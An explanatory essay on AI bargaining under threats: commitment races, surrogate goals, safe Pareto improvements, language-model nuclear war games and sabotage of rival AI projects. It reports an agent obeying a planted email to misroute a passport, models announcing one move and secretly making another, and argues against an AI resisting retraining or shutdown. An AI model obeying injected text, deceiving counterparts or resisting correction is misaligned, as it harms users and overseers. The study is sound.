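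How much this matters depends on the harm. Suppose a target that always refuses meets a coercive challenger, and with probability *m* the challenger misjudges the policy and burns the assets. Refusing is then worth 100(1 − *m*) on average, and always paying is worth 20, so refusing is better if *m* is below 0.8. If the fire would also kill people, and the target counts the total loss as 500, refusing is better only if *m* is below 0.16. So a firm may reasonably refuse to pay a ransom for its files but pay one to save an employee's life.

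### Commitment races

If both sides gain by committing first, they may rush to do so. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their actions want to make commitments as soon as possible, and that commitments made too soon can be disastrous.

In the base case, the target can bind itself to refuse any demand above 45, and the challenger can bind itself to fight unless it gets 75. If neither binds itself, they split the gains from peace evenly.

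| | Challenger stays flexible | Challenger commits to 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Target stays flexible | Target 40, challenger 60 | Target 25, challenger 75 |
| Target commits to 45 | Target 55, challenger 45 | Target 20, challenger 40 |

Each side does better by committing unless it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that the other has already committed. If both put that chance at 50%, both commit and they fight, even though each knows exactly how much harm a war would do.

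The problem would disappear if each side could see the other's commitment in time. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes two systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of something. If each needs time to check what the other has done, both may commit to the demand before either finds out. A system could promise to drop its demand if it conflicts with the other's, but the other would then have a reason to demand more.

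It might help to have a waiting period in which each side can withdraw its commitment after seeing the other's, but each side might then wait for the other to withdraw. Partial refusal can also reduce the damage if the two sides' demands are close. In the $10 game, if the proposer sincerely thinks its fair share is $6 and the other player thinks the proposer's fair share is $5, they still reach a deal about five times in six.

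It is unclear whether advanced AI systems would find a complete solution. The online post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent could avoid the other side's influence by not simulating that side before committing. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the method could stop a small conflict between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

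### Making an AI agent's commitments credible

A policy of refusal deters only challengers who believe it, and anyone can claim to have one. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* reviews how AI systems might make their commitments believable and finds serious weaknesses in every method.

The oldest proposal is to let each side read the other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both sides use this program, neither can gain by switching to one that cheats. But requiring an exact match is fragile, since two cooperative programs may differ by a single character. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), later programs avoid this problem by cooperating when they can prove that the other player will too.

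Today's AI models, with their billions of weights, are much harder to read, and Leskelä expects advanced systems may remain as opaque to one another as people are. Even readable code might not show how the agent will act, because the agent's owner could connect it to a machine that does something else.

Special hardware can help with part of this, because some chips have a protected area that can prove which program it is running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that this proof means little to an outsider who isn't allowed to see the program. Cryptography can prove that some program has a certain property without revealing the program, but it can't prove that the agent on the other end is running it. An auditor could solve this by inspecting the code and publishing its digital fingerprint, which the chip would then confirm matches the program it is running.

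Another obstacle is that cryptographic proofs of a computation are practical for small models but not for language models with billions of parameters, according to *VET Your Agent* (2025). Protected chips can handle models that an agent's owner runs directly. But many agents use a model through a large company's online service, and that company would have to change its servers.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that checks each of an agent's actions without looking inside the agent. The parties write a contract in a formal language, and the agent must attach to every action a mathematical proof that the action keeps the contract. A separate program, the Airlock, checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

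In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a travel agency's AI agent books a trip for a family. Its contract lets it commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. When an email tells the agent to send the passport somewhere else, the agent tries to obey, but it can't prove that the recipient is approved, so the passport isn't sent. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms hold even if the agent is hostile. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does, and they have to write terms that match their intentions.

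A firm could use such a contract to stop its purchasing agent from giving up more than 10. A supplier would then gain nothing by putting more pressure on the agent. But the supplier would turn to the firm's managers, who could still agree to pay more unless the firm had bound them too.

Leskelä also considers several approaches that depend on other parties:

- A powerful arbitrator could examine each system and vouch for its intentions, but the arbitrator might cost more than the agreements are worth.
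- Systems could vouch for others that they know well. If A and C both trust B, they can make agreements through B. These links depend on which systems happen to share a history or a design.
- A good reputation gives an agent a reason to keep its word while it expects more dealings. The reason weakens as the stakes rise, especially if the agent could eliminate its rivals by cheating once.

A simple automatic mechanism is easier to understand than an intelligent agent, but it can't adapt when something unexpected happens. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a system that could help launch a nuclear counterattack with little human involvement, but the Soviets told outsiders little about it, so it was only a weak deterrent. Similar systems have nearly caused mistaken launches because of details such as unusual weather.

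Leskelä suggests that cooperation may be easier to commit to than threats. Two parties that want to trade will help check each other's promises. A target gains nothing by helping a blackmailer prove that a threat is real, and no lawyer will write a kidnapper an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. This favors targets if verification requires both sides to cooperate, though crude automatic threats may not require it. A blackmailer has a reason to check a target's policy of refusal before making a threat that harms its own interests, but much less reason once it has committed to the threat.

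### Surrogate goals

A target that can't be sure of deterring every threat can also try to reduce the harm from threats that are carried out. One way to do this is with a surrogate goal, an extra goal that a principal gives its agent so that challengers will threaten that goal instead of something the principal cares about.

A challenger might tell a firm's AI agent to leave the local market or face $100 worth of negative advertising. If the firm has made its agent care just as much about stopping the challenger from burning $100 of the challenger's own money, the challenger can threaten to burn the money instead. The agent may still give in, but if it refuses and the challenger burns the money, the firm loses nothing.

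In the arson example, suppose the agent yields to a demand for 80 with probability 0.6. The threat is then worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 20 = 40 to the challenger. The target keeps 20 if the agent yields and nothing if it refuses, for an average of 12. With a surrogate goal, the challenger instead threatens to burn 20 of its own money and still expects to gain 40. The target now keeps 20 if the agent yields and 100 if it refuses, for an average of 52.

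The real and harmless threats are each worth 40 to the challenger, so it needs a small reason to choose the harmless one. The principal can supply that reason by picking a surrogate threat that is slightly easier to carry out. The principal could also have the agent yield a little less often to real threats, but that would be risky if a challenger didn't know about the surrogate goal.

The agent must also yield to both kinds of threat about equally often. The principal has a reason to cheat, because it loses nothing when the agent refuses a surrogate threat. If the agent yielded to surrogate threats only half the time, they would be worth 30 to the challenger, and the challenger would go back to threatening the assets. A challenger must therefore be able to check how the agent will behave, which brings back all the difficulties of making commitments credible.

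A surrogate goal offers no protection in the base case, where the challenger gains by fighting, because the challenger would not give up an expected 40 from fighting to burn its own money instead.

Once an agent cares about its surrogate goal, it has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, and so on. If each new surrogate has to be slightly more attractive to threaten than the last, the agent could end up giving away much more than it would have with only one.

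### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022 the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer described surrogate goals as one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. The parties can adopt it without agreeing on what is fair or who would have won.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never do this, because swerving is always better for them. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, so both players could gain if player 2 conceded and they shared the result.

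The players agree to play first on paper, each secretly writing "dare" or "swerve". What they write determines how they then act in the real game and who pays whom.

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

If one player writes "dare" and the other "swerve", the one who wrote "swerve" concedes and they divide the 8 into 5 and 3. If both write "swerve", they get 4 each. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise.

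Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so daring is exactly as attractive relative to swerving as before. Players who reason about both games in the same way should make the same choices, and nobody ends up worse off. The agreement has to leave some chance of a crash, because if daring became safe, both players would dare more often.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of agreement on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. Allowing the players to pay each other made safe improvements much more common and larger. It also tended to make the players' favorite agreements conflict more, since either side could use payments to claim a bigger share of the gain. Players may therefore have to bargain over which safe improvement to choose.

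In the base case, the two sides could also do better by bargaining as before but replacing any war with a simulated one and honoring the result. The target would still win everything with probability 0.4, but neither side would lose 20 in the fighting, so the target could expect 40 instead of 20 and the challenger 60 instead of 40. States can't do this because nobody can make the loser accept the result, but AI systems with reliable commitment devices might be able to.

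But if conflict becomes less destructive, each side has a reason to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that a party should join such an agreement only if the other won't raise its demands as a result. Suppose the target in the base case demands half the assets when it fears a real war, but 60% when it expects a simulated one. A challenger that would have accepted half may then prefer to stay out of the agreement.

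*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that can condition their actions on each other's programs. If the original programs would lead to a wasteful conflict, the agents switch to an outcome that is better for both. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that, under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to join this arrangement and ends up no worse off than if it had fully conceded. The assumptions are demanding. For example, the agents must be able to check what the others would have done in different circumstances, and must not expect those who stay out to punish those who join.

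Oesterheld has also identified a gap in the argument, which is that a surrogate goal may improve on the old way of bargaining and still be worse than some other policy. In the arson example, a surrogate goal raises the target's payoff from 12 to 52, but the target would get 100 by refusing all threats if the challenger believed it would do so. An agent can also combine the two policies. If it always refuses, and a challenger wrongly expects it to give in, the target does far better when the challenger has threatened to burn the challenger's own money than when the threat was arson.

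The timing of a surrogate goal may also matter. An agent that already has one when it sets its demands has something to lose. A principal that sets the demands itself has less reason for restraint if it knows that any threats will target the surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore worries that early decisions could rule these agreements out. If a developer forbids its AI system to change its goals without human approval, the Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach anyone for approval. Such an exception would weaken an important safeguard, and the system might misjudge when it applies. It seems safer for people to decide on any surrogate goal before they deploy the system.

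### Building surrogate goals into language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can respond to surrogate threats as they would to real ones. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The real threat is to spread damaging rumors, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money on pineapple pizzas.

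The experiment compared how often each model gave in, using 20 sampled decisions per scenario. The instructions had to be adjusted first, because some models never gave in and others gave in to ineffective threats as often as to effective ones. The adjusted instructions told the models to ignore ineffective threats and give in to highly effective ones. The results therefore reflect how the models copy a given pattern of behavior and don't show how they would respond on their own.

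The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in a prompt and instruct the model to adopt one. The researchers also tried fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. They trained GPT-3.5 to give surrogate threats the same answers it had given to the matching real threats, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.

The remaining method divided the task into three steps. The model first decided whether the text contained a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrote the threat as the corresponding real one. It then answered the rewritten text in a new conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals. This kept the model from knowing that the original threat was harmless, which might otherwise have made it less willing to give in.

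Fine-tuning produced responses closest to those the models gave to real threats. The three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. Neither fine-tuning nor the three-step method measurably changed how the models responded to real threats. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

Oesterheld and colleagues also used 1,216 other scenarios to test whether the models would start protecting money from fire when nobody was making a threat. An agent with this side effect might waste its owner's resources campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes.

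| Method | Approximate change in behavior without a threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Just over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10% |

The three-step method also had little or no effect on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt hurt some models but not others. GPT-4 didn't do much worse with it, but Claude 3 Opus did, mostly because it refused more questions.

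The three-step method seems the best choice on these results, but small errors could still matter. In the arson example, if the agent yielded to surrogate threats 57% of the time instead of 60%, the surrogate threat would have to cost the challenger about 13 instead of 20 to remain as attractive as the real one. If the agent yielded 50% of the time, even a free surrogate threat would be no better for the challenger than the real one.

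The experiment had no challengers, so it doesn't show whether anyone would believe the surrogate goal or choose to threaten it. The models were also several generations old, and newer ones may do better at the task. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real firm might answer negative advertising with a campaign of its own. The equivalent response to a threat to burn money is unclear.

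### Who should set the policy

A firm should choose its AI agent's policy for answering threats itself, because the firm bears the loss if a challenger carries out a threat. Managers may want to be able to overrule the agent when lives are at risk. But challengers who know managers can do this will have more reason to threaten lives, so the firm has to decide whether the ability to give in is worth the extra danger. The agent should report every threat it receives, including those it refuses.

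An AI system that expects people to restrict it has no right to adopt such a policy against them. If it refused to comply, it would also be misjudging why they act. People who warn that they will retrain or shut down a system usually intend to do so because they think it needs correcting, much as the bank wants its money back. Ignoring the warning would not remove that reason and would probably give them another.

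## How language models behave in threatening situations

Most of the evidence on how language models respond to threats comes from war games in which models play national leaders. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran one of the most detailed.

### Payne's crisis simulation

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play 21 simulated nuclear crises over 329 turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The models led two fictional states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, one with more and better nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army.

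On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then publicly announced what it intended to do and privately chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides chose at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first.

The 30 available actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions in words, but Payne gave each action a number, such as 0 for returning to the starting line, 450 for a first battlefield nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. With some exceptions, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory. A side won outright if it got far enough ahead. Otherwise, the side with more territory won when time ran out.

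The models often did not do what they had announced. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At middle levels, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time, and its opponents did not adjust even though they could see its recent record.

The simulation also sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident. These accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its opponent that an action was unintended, although the instructions invited it to consider doing so.

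### Threats and concessions

The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%. Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the other 73% includes opponents that carried on as before. There is also no baseline for how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so we can't tell whether the threats made any difference.

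GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, so the overall rate mostly reflects that model, which often threatened to do more than it did. Claude made only 34 threats and its actions matched them more closely, but its opponents de-escalated at almost the same rate, 29%.

Nuclear actions didn't work much better. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear actions, which include alerts and threats as well as strikes. For actions at or above the level of a battlefield strike, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14%, based on only 28 cases, in another. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's summary for the university's website, gives 25% for battlefield strikes alone, which doesn't match either figure.

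None of the models chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting line, which they did 45 times, in about 7% of their choices. Payne calls the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", and suggests that training may make models unable to give in, or that they may reason that any concession would ruin their reputation.

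A simpler possible explanation is that a model that never conceded understood the rules of the game. A concession lost territory and gained nothing, because the two sides had no way to agree on a division and end the game. Conceding early makes sense only if the challenger may then stop, and here the opponent had every reason to continue. The instructions also discouraged conceding, and in one scenario included a warning that backing down would drive allies away.

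### What the deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew from the start. Half of these twelve ended in outright victory more than two turns before the deadline. The table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
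|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 usually went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward when there was no deadline, but it typically threatened the enemy's cities when there was one. In a contest for mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", and won by launching a limited nuclear strike. In another game, Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2, after holding back for 18 turns, ordered several battlefield strikes on the 19th, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war.

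Payne's explanation is that safety training makes GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but doesn't forbid it, so the prospect of certain defeat can overcome the reluctance. This is plausible, but Payne notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it.

Luck alone is an unlikely explanation, since if deadlines made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in the deadline games only about 3% of the time. But the win rate exaggerates the change in behavior. GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 on Payne's scale without a deadline to 200 with one, compared with about 185 for the other two models without a deadline. The more aggressive side usually gained territory, so GPT-5.2 would have won more games after such a rise, whatever caused it.

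The deadlines may not have caused the difference in behavior, because no scenario in the main comparison was run both with and without one. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers, while the games with deadlines included one in which the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and one in which it planned to overthrow the government. The models were told that survival required "decisive nuclear action" in the first and that "all options must be considered" in the second. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war on turn 4 of the first scenario, the only such choice in the tournament, and this was roughly what the instructions recommended.

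Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, but argues that differences between scenarios don't explain the change because each model behaved so consistently across them. Payne also mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the nuclear attack scenario when no deadline was enforced. Those rounds would be the most useful comparison, but the paper gives no figures for them.

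The timing of GPT-5.2's late strikes doesn't settle whether it planned for defeat. A model that expected to lose might escalate early, while it could still recover from a setback, or wait until the last turn, when the opponent would have no chance to respond. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 built up its reputation for restraint on purpose. The reasoning it gave before the strikes is about being behind with almost no turns left, which looks more like a reaction to imminent defeat than a plan made in advance.

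### Other experiments

Earlier studies had found that models tend to escalate. Payne reports that Rivera and colleagues found this in 2024 with several models in simplified conflicts. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. These results are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models several times.

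*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) used a simpler design that separates causes better. GPT-4o mini read five stories about a nuclear power considering a military intervention and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly it favored going ahead. Each story had 128 versions, one for each combination of high and low values of seven factors, and Chupilkin ran every version 100 times. Strong domestic support raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. Harms such as deaths, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by roughly 5 to 10.

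One of the seven facts was whether the window of opportunity would close soon or stay open for a year. It had a clear effect in only two of the five stories, though it had a larger effect on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are more capable models. The limited effect seems to conflict with Payne's finding that models argued for acting before the balance shifted in every game about a rising power.

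The difference may come from the instructions. In one of Payne's games, Claude cited an instruction that "this opportunity may not come again", so it may have been repeating an argument from its prompt. In Chupilkin's stories, the closing window of opportunity was one line in a list of seven. Neither study tests the reasoning behind preventive attack very well, because a leader who may lose a chance to invade isn't necessarily expecting a threat.

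Leo Keay, writing for the London defense think tank RUSI, objects that abstract scenarios like Payne's reveal little about how real crises escalate. Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations of more specific crises, including one over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear weapons tended to appear when a side was about to lose a conventional war, which fits GPT-5.2's late strikes. But most of Keay's crises ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining, while most of Payne's ended in outright victory.

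Keay reports that exercises with human players also suggested that nuclear use is most likely when conventional defeat is imminent. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Keay gave the model material that included lessons from war games.

Models may behave very differently in an ordinary job. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026), by Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML), tests whether a model will, without being told to, threaten another AI worker that politely declines a task. Results differed by developer, and Anthropic's models neither threatened the worker nor falsely reported success. But in Payne's games, Claude threatened the enemy's cities about two thirds of the time. CaML may have tested different versions of Claude, but the model's role probably explains much of the difference.

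There is less evidence on bargaining. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo et al., 2026) found that threats between agents had small and uneven effects, and that negotiations ending without a deal largely offset the gains from threats.

An agent that receives a demand also has to recognize whether the demand is a threat. A supplier is making an offer if it will cut its price by 10% in return for a longer contract, and a threat if it will raise its price by 10% unless it gets one. An agent with a policy of refusing threats would lose good deals if it mistook offers for threats. Karbing, Torr and Hammond (2026) study how agents reason about this distinction in *How LLMs Distinguish Threats from Offers*, which was forthcoming as of November 2026.

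A model may correctly describe a coming threat and still fail to prepare for it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that negotiating agents could model the other side's preferences accurately but didn't reliably use this knowledge to get better results. Payne saw something similar when Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, and then predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back.

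### How far the results reach

The models in Payne's games were playing characters. One leader's briefing listed credibility among his main concerns, and the other leader had a high tolerance for risk, so a model that stood firm may have been acting in character. Payne replies that different models behaved differently with the same briefings, and that each kept its style whichever state it led. So the briefings didn't determine everything, but a model might still behave differently without them. The surrogate-goal experiment has a similar limitation, because Oesterheld and colleagues told the models which threats to give in to.

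Nothing real was at stake either, and models seem to treat a game differently from a request for advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. So a model's willingness to use nuclear weapons in a game doesn't show what it would recommend to a government. But a government can't rely on the refusals, since an adviser could get around them by describing a real crisis as a game.

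The range of situations tested is also narrow. Payne's seven scenarios all involve two nuclear powers, each with some military advantage over the other. A weak state that depends on its challenger has different choices. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) tests models on such a case, American pressure on Denmark over Greenland.

There were few games, and developers have since replaced the models, so the exact percentages matter less than how much behavior changed with the situation. A developer that tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have thought it much more restrained than it was in the other games.

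None of these experiments tests whether models prepare for coercion before it starts. Payne's crises have already begun on the first turn, and the models can't look for a second supplier, hide assets or form a new alliance. Chupilkin's model can only output how strongly it favors an intervention.

### A direct test of preemptive adjustment

A direct test would tell a model the chance of a later threat and measure what the model does before the threat arrives. Suppose a model manages a firm's purchasing for ten rounds. The firm has a contract worth 100, and in round 10 its supplier may threaten to cut the firm off unless it pays 60. The model can set up a second supplier for 10, which reduces what the first supplier can demand to 30. Setting up the second supplier takes three rounds, so a last-minute move like GPT-5.2's would come too late.

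The numbers are the same as in the earlier example of a country that depends on a global financial service, so here too preparing is worthwhile once the chance of a threat exceeds one third.

| Announced chance of a threat | Value of waiting | Value of preparing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 88 | 84 |
| 0.4 | 76 | 78 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 72 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |

The main measure would be how often the model sets up the second supplier at each level of risk. A model that plans well should rarely do this at a risk of 0.2 and usually do it at 0.6. Mistakes at 0.4 would mean less, because the two choices are worth almost the same there. If the model prepared equally often at every level, it would be ignoring the announced risk. The instructions shouldn't mention credibility or weakness, or suggest that preparing is wise.

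In a second version, the danger would be a fire at the supplier's factory, as likely as the threat and with the same losses for the firm. A model that prepared equally often in both versions would be treating the threat like any other risk. If it prepared more often for the threat, it would be reacting to the coercion itself.

The experiment should also vary the deadline independently of the story, which Payne's design didn't do. Each story would have two versions, one that gives the round in which the threat may come and one that says only that it won't come before round 5. A model that plans ahead could wait until round 7 to start if it knows the threat can come only in round 10, but should start by round 2 if it doesn't know the round.

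When a model fails to prepare, researchers could check whether it misunderstood the danger by asking a separate copy how much the firm could lose. Asking the same copy before it chooses might prompt it to prepare. Payne's models had to predict their opponent's next move every turn, which may have affected what they did.

Five levels of risk, two dangers and two forms of deadline make 20 versions of each story. With 40 stories and 10 runs of each version, the test would need 8,000 runs per model, an eighth of the number in Chupilkin's main experiment. Using many stories matters more than running each one many times, because a hundred answers to the same story mostly show how the model reacts to that story.

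Researchers could then add other responses, such as letting the firm pay 15 at the start for a binding promise that the supplier will make no threat. That would leave the firm with 85 whatever the risk, which is better than waiting or preparing once the chance of a threat exceeds one in four. If a model still never conceded, the rules couldn't explain why, whereas they might in Payne's games.

The model should also have the option of asking the firm's managers what to do or sabotaging the supplier. If the model chose sabotage more often as the announced risk rose, the firm would have good reason not to let it plan for threats unsupervised.

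## States that expect a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI

A decisive strategic advantage is enough power for one state to get the outcomes it wants against all rivals indefinitely. Some people who work on AI think the first state to build far more capable systems than anyone else could gain this advantage. A rival that expects this may have no time to arm or find allies, and may consider attacking the AI program while it still can. This is an extreme case of shifting power, because a state that will soon be able to take everything can't credibly promise that it will take less.

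### The case for acting now

The argument needs four premises: a decisive advantage is possible, other states can foresee it in time to act, the state that gains it would use it to coerce them, and acting now would prevent it.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) base the first premise on "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They argue that recursion could turn a lead of a few months into superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The leader could then invent weapons faster than others could respond. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that some analysts worry AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense.

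Fearon doubts this, because rivals could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other skeptics expect spies to erode any lead, or point out that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that a decisive advantage requires reducing the harm from retaliation to a tolerable level. This condition is hard to meet, because a defense that stops 98% of 300 incoming nuclear warheads still lets six through.

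The second premise is stronger for hardware than for progress in AI itself. A chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) notes that outsiders can observe large computing clusters and their energy use, although owners can hide who controls the computing power. Rendall and colleagues point out that states can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and that tests of them are often inaccurate. Critics worry that recursion could take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. A state could therefore notice the danger too late, or attack a project that was never close to success.

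Hendrycks and Khoja defend the third premise by arguing that no state could trust a rival with such power. An American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. But distrust doesn't show that the leader would attack, and rivals may be unsure whether it would. Private ownership of the leading AI companies may not reassure them either. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

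A state may also fear that a rival will lose control of its own AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this as a separate motive for sabotage. This motive doesn't depend on the third premise, and even the rival's allies might share it.

A state could plausibly delay a rival's AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centers are too large and hot to put underground easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. It is less clear that a delay would be enough to prevent a decisive advantage. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis by MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, says that such schemes assume outsiders can detect and interrupt progress early enough to prevent superintelligence. After an attack, the rival might still have its researchers and copies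 of its models, and it could rebuild in secret.

### How the premises combine

Suppose a state values its independence at 100 and would lose that independence entirely if a rival used a decisive advantage to coerce it. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project would produce such an advantage, *u* the chance that the rival would then use it for coercion, and *w* the chance that an attack now would prevent the advantage. The possibility of a false alarm lowers *p*, and the possibility of noticing the project too late lowers *w*. Attacking gains the state 100 × *p* × *u* × *w* on average, before subtracting what it would lose by attacking.

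| Value of *p*, *u* and *w* | Average gain from attacking |
|---|---|
| 0.5 each | 12.5 |
| 0.7 each | 34.3 |
| 0.8 each | 51.2 |
| 0.9 each | 72.9 |

If a war would cause a loss of 40, the state should attack when all three chances are 0.8 but not when they are 0.7. If the war might turn nuclear and would cause an average loss of 80, the state should not attack even when all three chances are 0.9.

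Sabotage requires much less certainty. A cyberattack that costs 5 and has only a 30% chance of working is worthwhile even if *p* and *u* are both 0.5, because its expected benefit is 7.5. But a 10% chance of leading to the war, which costs 80, raises the attack's expected cost to 13, so it is no longer worthwhile. Whether the state should sabotage the project therefore depends heavily on how well it can judge the risk of escalation.

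### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that major powers keep the peace by threatening to sabotage any AI project that seems likely to give one state control over the rest. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that each side would survive a nuclear attack with enough weapons to destroy the attacker.

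The sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or the secret corruption of a model and escalate to the destruction of data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that states may end up in such a standoff by default, and that the threat of sabotage alone might persuade them to limit their own projects. Hendrycks and Khoja want to make the standoff more stable by having states discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, agree on inspections, and avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a major escalation.

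*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, breaks the argument into three claims: China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, China would therefore sabotage the American project, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The last claim is hard to rely on because China would face the same risk and might be the one to back down.

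Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, object that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. A state that halts its project loses about as much as it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well continue.

The force of this objection depends on how reliable the sabotage is. Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. A state will go ahead unless sabotage would stop the project at least 90% of the time. If successful sabotage would also do 30 worth of other damage, a success rate of about 70% is enough to deter the state. Sabotage can therefore deter a state, but it has to be very reliable or do damage beyond stopping the project.

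Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a determined state, because the state would have to spend money on protection instead of research and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. But protection can also restore the incentive to continue. For example, a state would give up a project with a 95% chance of failure, but would continue if spending another 30 on protection cut that chance to 50% and left an expected gain of 10.

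This is a good reason for the proposal to discourage heavy protection, but many measures that keep out a rival government also keep out criminals and terrorists. The Perry World House chapter argues that the United States and China both have an interest in preventing smaller states and terrorists from stealing the most capable models.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expects the scheme to fail. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could retaliate reliably or identify the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage stops a project directly, so it works without retaliation and even if the victim doesn't know who was responsible. This is a fair reply for an attack meant only to disable a project. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, limited sabotage to serve as a warning, and a warning is useless if the victim thinks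 its data center had an ordinary fault. The victim might also retaliate against the wrong country.

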